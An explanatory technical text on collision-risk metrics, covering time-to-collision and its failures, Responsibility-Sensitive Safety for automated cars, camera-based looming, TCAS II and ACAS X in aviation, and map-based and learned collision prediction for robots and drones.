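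This version assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction. If a 16-metre trailer is turned by five degrees, its far end is 1.4 metres to one side of where the formula puts it, which is more than the gap in the example. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts the other vehicle's speed and outline into the car's own coordinates, and treats a lorry's tractor and trailer as separate bodies with separate headings. In 30 driving-simulator tests where a lorry cut in on a car, the new measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, and the earlier formula identified 7. These figures do not include the rate of false alarms during ordinary lane changes.

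Junctions cause a related problem. If the software represents each car as a point, two crossing cars count as colliding only if both points reach exactly the same place at the same time. Suppose both drive at 10 m/s and one reaches the crossing point 0.2 seconds before the other. It is only two metres past that point when the other arrives, and since cars are about five metres long, their bodies collide. The points never meet, however, so the TTC is infinite. Westhofen and colleagues consider this the main reason not to rely on TTC alone at junctions.

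One alternative is the distance of closest encounter, the smallest distance the two vehicles will reach if neither changes speed or heading. It resembles the safety value, except that the agent cannot act. It remains finite when the paths narrowly miss each other, so software can compare it with the sizes of the vehicles.

### Two cars at the same speed

TTC can also fail when both vehicles are in the same lane and the measurements are perfect. Suppose one car follows another at a distance of ten metres, both driving at 30 m/s. The gap is not shrinking, so the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, even though the rear car is tailgating with a time headway of only a third of a second.

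Now the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower reacts after one second and brakes just as hard. Both need the same distance to stop once they brake, but the follower travels 30 metres before it starts braking, so it needs a gap of 30 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, it hits the leader after 1.75 seconds, at a relative speed of 8 m/s.

A faster reaction helps only if the signal that triggers it comes early enough. An automated car with a delay of 0.1 seconds would need a gap of three metres if it responded directly to the leader's braking. If it instead waits until the TTC falls below 1.5 seconds, the alarm comes 0.68 seconds after the leader brakes. With its own delay added, the car needs a gap of 23 metres, which is more than it has, and it crashes. A modified TTC, which assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed, drops to 1.6 seconds as soon as the leader brakes and passes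 the threshold less than a tenth of a second later. That is early enough for the automated car to stop in time if it can measure the leader's deceleration immediately.

Before the leader brakes, however, the modified TTC is infinite too. Any metric that extrapolates the current motion will miss the danger of this gap, because it comes from braking that has not started yet. The follower has to work out what would happen if the leader braked.

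Engineers have been able to calculate this since TTC was introduced in 1972. Davis and colleagues cite Brill's model of rear-end collisions from the same year, in which a crash occurs if the gap plus the leader's stopping distance is shorter than the follower's reaction distance plus its stopping distance.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this comparison into a rule for automated cars. They work for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that belonged to Intel at the time, and call their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum distance to the car ahead is:

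*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v₁ρ + ½αρ² + (v₁ + αρ)²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)*

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here *v₁* is the follower's speed, *v₂* the leader's speed and *ρ* the follower's reaction time. The follower may still be accelerating when the leader brakes, and *α* is its maximum acceleration during the reaction time. The follower then brakes at a rate of at least *a₁*, and the leader at a rate of at most *a₂*.

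The formula assumes that the follower accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes to a stop from the higher speed. It subtracts the leader's stopping distance because the leader also moves forward while braking. If the leader is stationary and the follower does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance used in the braking margin.

The proof relies on the leader braking harder than the follower. After their speeds match, the follower is faster and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so checking those two moments is enough.

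When the gap becomes too short, RSS allows the car to do anything during the reaction time except accelerate harder than *α*. After that, the car must brake at *a₁* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than *a₂* and does not roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, to confirm this result for driving in one direction along a lane.

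The assumed limits distinguish RSS from a worst-case metric. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject worst-case assumptions because, under them, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway would never count as safe. RSS instead gives each road user duties and lets the others assume those duties will be met. For instance, the follower must keep its distance, and nobody may cut in recklessly. A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short, so a lorry in the next lane is acceptable as long as the sideways gap exceeds its minimum.

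The duties also keep the computation simple. For each nearby car, RSS computes the highest acceleration still allowed, and the lowest of these limits satisfies all of them. RSS never requires a car to speed up for one vehicle and brake for another, so it avoids the problem of the robot that can dodge either of two pedestrians but not both.

### How the assumptions set the distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for reaction time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the follower's comfortable braking and 8 m/s² for the leader's emergency braking. The table applies these values to two cars at 30 m/s and then varies them.

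| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 11 m |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 81 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 126 m |

The ten-metre gap that was harmless according to TTC is shorter than all of these safe distances. The largest distance is 11 times the smallest, although the traffic situation is the same in every row. The sample values are moderate, since at 60 km/h they give 25 metres, slightly less than the 26.7 metres in the UN regulation.

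The follower's assumed braking affects the required distance most. If the follower may plan to brake fully, the distance shrinks from 70 metres to 11. A car 50 metres behind its leader violates the rule with the sample values but could still easily avoid a collision by braking hard. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical traffic scenarios for testing, attributes such overestimates to the reaction time and the cautious braking assumptions. An RSS violation means that the car has used up its planned reserve. Triggering emergency braking at every violation would cause many false alarms, but the rule suits a car that can respond by easing off early.

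The formula can also give too short a distance because it compares only the places where the cars come to rest, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at only 4 m/s², and the follower reacts after one second, without accelerating, and brakes at 8 m/s². The follower needs 26 metres less than the leader to stop, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the leader slows down while the follower is still reacting, and the gap shrinks by four metres before the follower's speed falls to the leader's. If the cars started three metres apart, they would collide before either stopped. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the leader has the better brakes. The case may well arise when an automated car follows a heavily loaded lorry, and Koopman and colleagues add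 a term to the formula to cover it.

### Who chooses the parameters?

The main objection to RSS is that the difficult decision lies in choosing the parameters, which happens before any of the mathematics is applied. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum distance for two cars at 25 m/s with a reaction time of half a second, and obtained anything from 1.4 to 727 metres depending on how well each car can brake. The longest distance is for a car on ice following one with excellent grip, which the calculation treats as stopping instantly. A proof meant to hold in all conditions has to allow for such gaps, although no road user would accept them on a dry day.

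The follower often cannot know the right values either. The leader may have better tyres or brakes than are standard for its model. The follower's own brakes may be worn, hot or wet, and one car may brake on a cleared strip of road while the other brakes on snow just beside it. Intel funded this analysis and employed one of its authors, so the objection does not come from opponents of RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge in their original paper that a higher limit for the leader's braking makes the assumption more likely to hold but the driving more defensive, and that with an infinite limit the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should set the values, because these determine what road users may expect of each other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that human drivers make such assumptions all the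 time. They expect the car ahead to brake like an ordinary car, not a racing car, and planning for a racing car would be safe but would hold up traffic. Hasuo compares the assumptions to a contract that makes whoever breaks it liable if a crash happens.

This reply is convincing on the question of responsibility. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts, and a regulator is better placed than a programmer to draw it. RSS also puts its assumptions into numbers that anyone can inspect and dispute, while the infinite TTC of two tailgating cars rests on the unstated assumption that the leader will never brake. But if the regulation assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it actually brakes at 10, the follower may crash without being to blame. Hasuo likewise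 considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents.

Better information could narrow the range of values. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised the right category, and it can be cautious when in doubt, for example by assuming ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting the motion of other vehicles, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their recent driving. This makes the assumptions more realistic on average, but the RSS guarantee depends on how hard a car can brake in an emergency, which a few minutes of gentle braking do not show.

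## Time to collision from a single sensor: cameras and aircraft transponders

Time to collision (TTC) is distance divided by closing speed, but an agent with a single camera can estimate it without knowing either, using how quickly an object grows in the image. The collision avoidance system on airliners measures the range to other aircraft well but their direction only roughly, and since 1990 it has triggered alarms by dividing range by closing speed.

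### Growth in the image

Take a flat object of width *W* that faces the camera from a distance *Z* and approaches at a constant speed *v*. For small angles, its angular size is *s = W/Z*. As the distance shrinks, this size grows at a rate of *ṡ = Wv/Z²*. Dividing the size by its growth rate gives:

*s/ṡ = (W/Z) / (Wv/Z²) = Z/v*

Dividing an object's angular width by its rate of growth cancels the physical width and leaves distance over closing speed, which is TTC. An object that is 2° wide and grows by 0.5° per second will arrive in 4 seconds. It could be a car 1.8 metres wide, 52 metres away and closing at 13 m/s, or a lorry 2.5 metres wide, 72 metres away and closing at 18 m/s. The lorry requires harder braking, but the software cannot determine this from the camera image without the object's width, distance or speed.

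A camera can still show whether a car is braking hard enough. Johnson's *Image Space Potential Fields* judges this by the rate at which TTC changes. At constant speed, TTC falls by one second per second. If a car at speed *v* brakes at a constant deceleration *a* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *Z*, TTC changes at a rate of *−1 + aZ/v²*. The deceleration needed to stop at the obstacle, *v²/(2Z)*, gives a rate of exactly −0.5, so braking is sufficient if TTC falls by no more than half a second per second. For a car 40 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² gives a rate of −0.6, which is too weak to stop in time, while 1.5 m/s² gives −0.4, which is sufficient.

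The growth rate is hard to measure accurately. If a camera spreads 2,000 pixels over 100°, each pixel covers 0.05°, so the object in the example grows by only one pixel in a tenth of a second. An error of one pixel could double the apparent growth rate or reduce it to zero. Comparing images further apart in time helps, but it delays the estimate. Software can also use optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image. Johnson points out that the computation then does not depend on the number of objects in the scene, but that optical flow is noisy and prone to error.

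### When image growth misleads

Like TTC for road vehicles, the formula assumes a constant closing speed, so its estimate is too long if the car ahead starts to brake. Johnson's version also requires the visible face of the object to stay roughly parallel to the image. An object can slide sideways or roll like a wheel facing the camera without changing size in the image, but its size changes if it turns to show another side. For example, if a van two metres wide and five metres long starts to turn into a side street at 10° per second, its outline widens by 0.87 metres per second as its side comes into view. The camera estimate is then 2.3 seconds, even if the distance to the van stays the same.

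Turning the camera causes errors too, especially if the software tracks a single point instead of a whole object. *MobileNeTTT* (2026) describes using a point's movement across the image to estimate how long a robot will take to draw level with it. Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a pillar that is 20 metres ahead and two metres to one side. The pillar appears 5.7° from the centre and moves outwards at 2.8° per second, which gives the correct estimate of two seconds. If the vehicle turns at 1° per second, the estimate becomes 3.1 or 1.5 seconds, depending on the direction. The robot can avoid this error by measuring only while it drives straight, but *MobileNeTTT* notes that it then has to turn without updated estimates.

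A short time to collision (TTC) does not always mean a collision. *OWL* (2026) distinguishes TTC, which depends on depth, from looming, which depends on range. Depth is the distance along the camera's line of sight, while range is the straight-line distance to the object. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and a post is 10 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side. Dividing depth by speed gives one second. The range is 14.1 metres and shrinks at 7.1 m/s, so dividing range by its rate of decrease gives two seconds. Neither result shows that the vehicle will pass 10 metres to the side of the post.

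An object's position in the camera image can show whether it is on a collision course. If neither the vehicle nor the object changes speed or heading, an object on a collision course grows in the image but stays in the same direction, while one that the vehicle will pass, such as a post, drifts outwards. An agent therefore needs an accurate direction to the object as well as a time to collision, and airliners don't have an accurate direction.

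### How TCAS II measures time

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. The US Congress made it compulsory for airliners after one collided with a light aircraft over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which also answer air traffic control radar. The delay before a reply gives the range, and the reply normally includes the altitude. The change in range between replies gives the closing speed. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its booklet on TCAS II that the system offers no protection against aircraft without a working transponder.

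The antenna also provides a bearing, but it is too imprecise to show which way the other aircraft is flying, according to the US accident investigators' report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026). The collision, between an airliner and an Army helicopter, killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025.

TCAS II uses tau, the range divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart and closing at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour) have a tau of 40 seconds. The FAA credits the idea to John Morrell of the manufacturer Bendix, who worked on collision avoidance in the 1950s.

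At altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, a tau below 40 seconds can trigger a traffic advisory, a warning to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible maneuver. Below 25 seconds, the system can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed that pilots must follow immediately. The table gives the FAA's thresholds for tau and for DMOD, a range limit for slow encounters.

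| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | DMOD for resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nautical miles |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nautical miles |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nautical miles |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nautical miles |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nautical miles |

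A time threshold suits airliners better than cars because an airliner escapes vertically, and climbing a few hundred feet takes the same time whether the other aircraft approaches at 100 knots or 500. A car needs more time to stop at higher closing speeds. TCAS II is designed for a pilot who responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft in level flight would climb or descend about 460 feet in 25 seconds. The target separation at this altitude is at least 350 feet, which leaves four to five seconds to spare even if both aircraft start at the same height.

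### Slow closure and modified tau

Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a tau of 180 seconds, far above either threshold. But if one turned towards the other with a sideways acceleration of a third of *g*, they could collide in about 22 seconds.

Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, explains that the designers wanted to allow for an acceleration of this size. An aircraft that starts with no closing speed and accelerates at 3.27 m/s² covers ½ × 3.27 × 25² = 1,022 metres in 25 seconds, or 0.55 nautical miles, which is the DMOD value for 5,000 to 10,000 feet. The same calculation gives the other values in the table to within 0.02 nautical miles.

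TCAS II includes DMOD in its range test by replacing tau with modified tau, where *r* is the range and *c* the closing speed:

*modified tau = (r² − DMOD²) / (r × c)*

For two aircraft that fly straight at constant speed and will miss each other by DMOD, modified tau is exactly the time left until they are closest. If their relative speed is *w* and *t* seconds remain, then *r² = DMOD² + (wt)²* by Pythagoras. Differentiating this gives a closing speed of *c = w²t/r*. The top of the fraction is therefore *w²t²* and the bottom is *w²t*, so the result is *t*. When the aircraft are closer than DMOD, the formula would give a negative number, so the software sets modified tau to zero.

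The table uses the DMOD of 0.55 nautical miles.

| Range | Closing speed | Tau | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 450 knots | 24 s | 23 s |
| 1 nautical mile | 100 knots | 36 s | 25 s |
| 0.6 nautical miles | 10 knots | 216 s | 35 s |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 10 knots | 180 s | 0 s |

The change hardly affects fast encounters, but it moves the 100-knot encounter to the threshold of a resolution advisory. It also puts the aircraft that are half a nautical mile apart within the alarm limit.

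Modified tau works less well when TCAS II uses it to predict vertical separation. The system treats the period between modified tau and ordinary tau as the time in which a collision could happen. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and takes the smaller of the vertical separations at the start and end of this period, or zero if the aircraft cross in altitude during it. When two aircraft are near each other, the period can start much too early. In one of Kuchar's examples, two aircraft are 1.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 500 feet per second. The period lasts about 13 seconds, whereas an exact calculation with an acceleration of a third of *g* gives a quarter of a second. The system may therefore predict that the aircraft will cross in altitude when they could collide, although they will cross well before they meet, and may send the pilot in the wrong direction. In one simulation,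 it ordered a descent that led to a vertical chase and a near-collision. With the exact formula, it ordered a climb that resolved the encounter.

Kuchar also tested whether the exact formula would make the whole system safer. He simulated 200,000 encounters for each combination of formula, equipment and pilot response in each of five altitude layers. The exact formula greatly reduced near-collisions with aircraft without TCAS in the highest layer, where the simulation included many slow closures. But it made the results slightly worse when averaged over all layers, possibly because engineers had tuned the rest of the system around the old formula. Kuchar concluded that the results did not justify the change, although the weakness remained. He noted that nobody had found a case of the weakness causing trouble in actual flight, and that his simulation probably exaggerated how often such encounters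 occur.

### Vertical separation and harmless passes

Aircraft often fly directly above one another with no danger of collision, so a short range tau is not enough for a resolution advisory. TCAS II also calculates a vertical tau, the altitude difference divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the vertical test is met if the vertical tau is below 25 seconds or the altitude difference is below 600 feet. The 600-foot limit covers aircraft whose altitudes are converging slowly, just as DMOD does for range. An aircraft that stays 1,000 feet above another does not trigger an advisory, however short the range tau is.

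The vertical test can still give false alarms because it does not account for a pilot's intention to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below an airliner in level flight. When it is 1,250 feet below, the vertical tau is 25 seconds, so the airliner may receive a resolution advisory even though both pilots are following their clearances. Version 7.0 of TCAS II can delay the level aircraft's advisory slightly to give the other aircraft time to level off. The NTSB reports that high vertical speeds still trigger such advisories.

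Passing at a safe distance to the side causes another type of false alarm. If two aircraft will miss each other by a distance *D* at a relative speed *w*, tau falls to a minimum of *2D/w* and then rises again. At 500 knots and a miss distance of 1.5 nautical miles, the minimum is 21.6 seconds. If the aircraft are also at similar altitudes, both tests would trigger a resolution advisory.

To remove such cases, version 7.0 added a filter that uses range and bearing to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass. If the estimate is certain enough and the distance is large enough, the system does not issue the resolution advisory, or ends it early. The bearing measurement is rough, which limits how often the estimate is certain enough. A more permissive filter would remove more false alarms but could also suppress a necessary advisory.

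After identifying a threat, the system calculates the separation that climbing or descending would produce. It normally chooses the direction with more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can achieve the target separation without doing so. It then picks the mildest advisory that achieves that target. If both aircraft have TCAS II, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. This works only if the pilots comply. According to the FAA, pilots in the 2002 collision near Überlingen, Germany, manoeuvred against their advisory.

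### Protection against unnecessary advisories

Longer time thresholds would protect against more sudden manoeuvres, but would also trigger alarms for more harmless traffic. The FAA and the airlines rejected several systems from the late 1960s and early 1970s because they would have given too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports, and crews would have stopped trusting them. To limit such alarms, TCAS II uses shorter thresholds at low altitudes, where traffic is denser.

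TCAS II issues no resolution advisories near the ground. According to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the limit is 900 feet above the ground for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one, a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. In the collision near Washington, TCAS II worked as designed, giving the airliner's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory, because the aircraft was too low.

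In simulations of the accident that used the successor system, lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. This is strong evidence that the limit mattered in this accident, but it does not show how many unnecessary climbs the lower limit would cause during ordinary landings. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them.

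### ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of systems that succeeds TCAS II. Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, issues the same kinds of advisories but selects them differently. In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, explains that ACAS X replaces hard-coded rules with a table of numbers. Engineers have optimised this table using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, along with safety and operational goals.

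Engineers compute this table before the system goes into service. They work backwards from the closest approach, much as in the recursion for the safety value, but they weight the other aircraft's possible manoeuvres by likelihood instead of assuming the worst. They also assign penalties to near-collisions, alerts and changes of instruction. In flight, the system estimates the current situation from its sensors, looks up the expected penalty for each advisory and chooses the advisory with the lowest.

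For example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and one point for an advisory. In one encounter, the risk of collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.1% with an instruction to climb. The expected penalty is 5 points for doing nothing and 2 for the climb, including the point for the advisory, so the system tells the pilots to climb. In a second encounter, both risks are a tenth as high. The expected penalty is then 0.5 points for doing nothing and 1.1 for the climb, so the system does not alert the pilots. The decision depends on how much an advisory would reduce the risk, which tau does not measure. It also depends on the penalties and on how well the model matches real traffic, so the result is an estimate of risk rather than a precise metric.

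ACAS X also has better information because it can receive ADS-B broadcasts, in which aircraft transmit their satellite-based position and their velocity about once a second. It checks the broadcasts against transponder replies and uses the replies instead if the broadcasts are wrong. The Army helicopter near Washington was not broadcasting ADS-B, but its transponder replied to the airliner's TCAS II.

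Simulations in ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), a change to the international standards for civil aviation, found about 20% fewer near-collisions with ACAS Xa than with the latest version of TCAS II. They also found fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals between climb and descend. The NTSB cites a 65% reduction in the overall alert rate. Moving an alert threshold normally reduces either near-collisions or unnecessary alerts while increasing the other, so reducing both is a real improvement. The evidence comes from simulations based on recorded encounters, not from airline service. In a simulation of the Washington accident, ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS II, but like TCAS II it could not issue a resolution advisory, because it had the same altitude limits.

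Adoption of ACAS Xa has been slow. The technical standard was ready in 2018, and ICAO accepted the system as an alternative to TCAS II in 2022, but Boeing and Airbus would not install it before the EU recognised it in March 2025. In January 2026, the NTSB reported that no ACAS Xa system was in operation. The FAA no longer certifies new TCAS designs, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones. A product manager at the equipment maker ACSS told AIN that only entirely new aircraft types have to carry ACAS Xa, so he expects it to arrive between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify the version for uncrewed aircraft in 2027 and the helicopter version around 2029.

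The NTSB (2026) has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on both new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in November 2026 to require airliners and other civilian aircraft to carry ADS-B receivers, which show pilots the traffic around them, but had not settled the rules for military aircraft. In December, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement between the House and Senate committees. ADS-B receivers can also show where other aircraft are heading and warn pilots about nearby traffic, but pilots still need a system such as TCAS II or ACAS X to tell them which way to escape.

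## Metrics computed from sensor data and planned actions

TCAS II represents other aircraft as a short list of points, each with a range and an altitude. A robot walking through a cluttered room instead gets thousands of laser scanner points on walls, furniture and legs, which its software has to turn into a safety metric many times a second. The software can build a map and compute a safety function from it, or use a neural network trained on recorded runs or on exact safety values.

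### From laser points to a safety function

*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) describes a map-based system for four-legged and humanoid robots. The software removes scan points that belong to the ground or the robot itself, then marks each cell of a flat grid that contains a remaining point. Because a single scan leaves gaps on real obstacles and contains stray points, the software spreads each mark over the neighbouring cells, which strengthens clusters and leaves isolated points weak.

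Each cell also has a confidence between 0 and 1, which rises while the evidence for an obstacle is strong enough and otherwise decays. A cell becomes occupied when its confidence rises above an upper threshold and becomes free again only when its confidence falls below a lower one, which keeps it from flickering between the two states. If the thresholds were 0.7 and 0.3 and the confidence decayed exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, a cell with full confidence would stay occupied for 0.6 seconds after a ball had left it. A ball rolling at 1.5 m/s would then leave a 0.9-metre trail of occupied cells. Faster decay would shorten the trail, but real obstacles could vanish from the map between two detections.

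In a test with a rolling ball, the map covered 97.8% of the cells that an overhead video showed to be occupied. Marking only the raw points covered 10.9%, and a standard confidence map covered 24.6%. These figures measure recall. A map that marked every cell as occupied would score 100%, so they do not measure how much free space the map wrongly marked as occupied.

The software then shrinks the free space by the robot's outline, separately for each heading. A robot 70 centimetres long and 30 centimetres wide fits through a half-metre gap head-on but not sideways. On the remaining free space, the software solves Poisson's equation:

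*∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² = f*

Here *h* is the safety function, which is zero on the obstacle surfaces, and *f* is a negative function the designer chooses. The solution *h* resembles the height of a membrane fixed at the edges of the obstacles and pushed up between them, so it is positive wherever the robot fits.

Between two long walls 2 metres apart, with *f* = −2, the solution is *h = x(2 − x)*, where *x* is the distance from one wall. It rises from 0 at the walls to 1 in the middle. Signed distance also peaks in the middle, but its slope jumps from 1 to −1 there because the nearest wall changes. A robot steering by that slope would abruptly reverse direction as it crossed the middle. The slope of *h* instead shrinks gradually to zero there. A drawback is that *h* is not in metres. Half a metre from the wall, it is 0.75 in this corridor but 1.75 in a corridor 4 metres wide with the same *f*.

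Bahati, Bena and Ames introduced this use of Poisson's equation in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025). *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) applies it to robot arms in three dimensions and notes that a single solution covers obstacles of any shape. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) adds object types, so that the function changes more steeply near the obstacles that matter most. It also notes that, in practice, the safety guarantee of all such methods extends only as far as the map is correct.

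For moving obstacles, Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the current safety function, *h*, with an earlier one and assume that its value at each place keeps changing at the same rate. If *h* at one place has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45 in a tenth of a second, the forecast for 0.4 seconds later is 0.25. The software does not have to recognise the obstacle as an object or track it.

*h* does not depend on the robot's speed, so it ignores braking distance. The underlying motion model assumes the robot can reach any velocity instantly, so every free position beside a stationary obstacle counts as safe. The paper proves that the real robot stays safe if its leg controller follows the velocity commands closely enough, but a robot cannot follow a command that exceeds its top speed.

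Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the function in two roles by rolling balls at a four-legged robot. One layer of the system plans a short path along which *h* must not fall too quickly, and another corrects each velocity command using the same principle. The table gives the share of trials without a collision.

| Test | Planning only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
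| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so each is probably based on about ten trials, and differences of 10 or 20 points mean little. The drop from 90% to 30% for correction alone is larger. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of foresight and to the motion model, which omits the robot's limits. Faster balls required evasive movements that the robot could not make. Planning alone failed because it updated too slowly.

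### Predicting whether a plan ends in a collision

A robot can also learn from experience, without a map, which actions lead to collisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to predict the probability that a robot will collide while carrying out a sequence of planned commands, given a camera image. For a small drone, the image had only 16 by 16 grayscale pixels.

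To produce the labels, the software cuts each past run into overlapping pieces and pairs the image at the start of each piece with the commands that followed. It labels a piece 1 if the robot collided during it and 0 if not, so nobody has to measure distances or outline obstacles. In the tests with a real drone, each piece lasted 1.5 seconds. A human pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the software recorded each takeover as a collision, so some labels reflect the pilot's judgement.

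These labels record whether a plan led to a collision within the piece, not whether a collision was still avoidable when the piece ended. If a piece ends just before the drone reaches a wall at full speed, its label is 0 although the crash is already certain. MPrISM has the same weakness because its look-ahead is only one second. The opposite error is also possible, because a manoeuvre that is not on the robot's list may avoid a collision even when every plan on the list has a high collision probability.

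A network can also return a confident "no collision" for a scene unlike anything in its training data. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the data, and randomly switched off some units whenever they ran a network. The outputs tend to agree on familiar scenes and to differ on unfamiliar ones. The cautious estimate of the collision probability is:

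*P = L(μ + λσ)*, with *L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ)*

Here *μ* is the average of the raw outputs, *σ* is their spread, and the designer sets *λ* according to how cautious the robot should be. If *μ* is −3, the estimate without the spread is about 5%. With *σ* = 2 and *λ* = 1, it rises to 27%. The software measures the spread before applying *L*, because *L* turns all strongly negative outputs into probabilities near zero, which would hide most of their disagreement.

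The planner multiplied this probability by the square of the speed, so the robot moved slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and had its training collisions at low speed. To check whether the spread was informative, Kahn and colleagues replaced it with a constant in simulation. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one made the drone safer but much worse at its task. The results on a radio-controlled car were modest. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s when the planner used the spread, but after training it completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision either way. These figures combine only two experiments per version.

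*Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a planner for drones in corridors and mines. Its network takes a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, and the drone's forward speed and turning rate. It estimates the probability of a collision at each of 18 future time steps for 64 candidate plans, each with a fixed speed and steering angle. Early collisions add more to a plan's total penalty.

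A simulator produced about 1.5 million training examples. Commands issued after a crash cannot undo it, so the software could create more examples by replacing those commands with random ones and keeping the collision label. The training scenes also included obstacles with holes about the size of the drone or smaller. This discouraged the drone from flying into the gaps that real depth cameras often leave in the image at reflective surfaces.

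Nguyen and colleagues also accounted for errors in the drone's estimate of its own motion. Their software repeated each prediction with every combination of five slightly different sets of values for the speed and turning rate and five random variants of the image-processing network. For 64 plans this makes 1,600 predictions, and the whole cycle took 47 milliseconds on average. The planner penalized plans whose predictions varied widely.

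On validation data, the network had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 98.3%. In simulated flights among familiar obstacles with perfect speed estimates, the drone did not collide in 20 runs, with or without the allowance for uncertainty. With new obstacles, a commanded speed of 1.25 m/s and a speed estimate that was 1 m/s too low, the drone collided in all 20 runs without the allowance and in 10 of 20 with it. Because the test changed the obstacles and the speed estimate together, it does not show which contributed more to the collisions. High scores on validation data are still weak evidence of how the drone will perform in unfamiliar conditions.

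The planner discards every plan whose cost exceeds the safest plan's by more than a set amount, then chooses the remaining plan closest to the direction of the goal. Because this rule only compares plans with each other, the planner still picks one even if all 64 lead into a wall.

### What later predictors changed

Later predictors apply the same basic idea with different inputs and training. The drone in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) compares 256 plans that combine 8 vertical speeds with 32 turning rates. Its developers trained the predictor with enlarged safety margins around obstacles, so near misses also count against a plan. The drone therefore stays farther from obstacles, but the predictor's output overstates the probability of actual contact.

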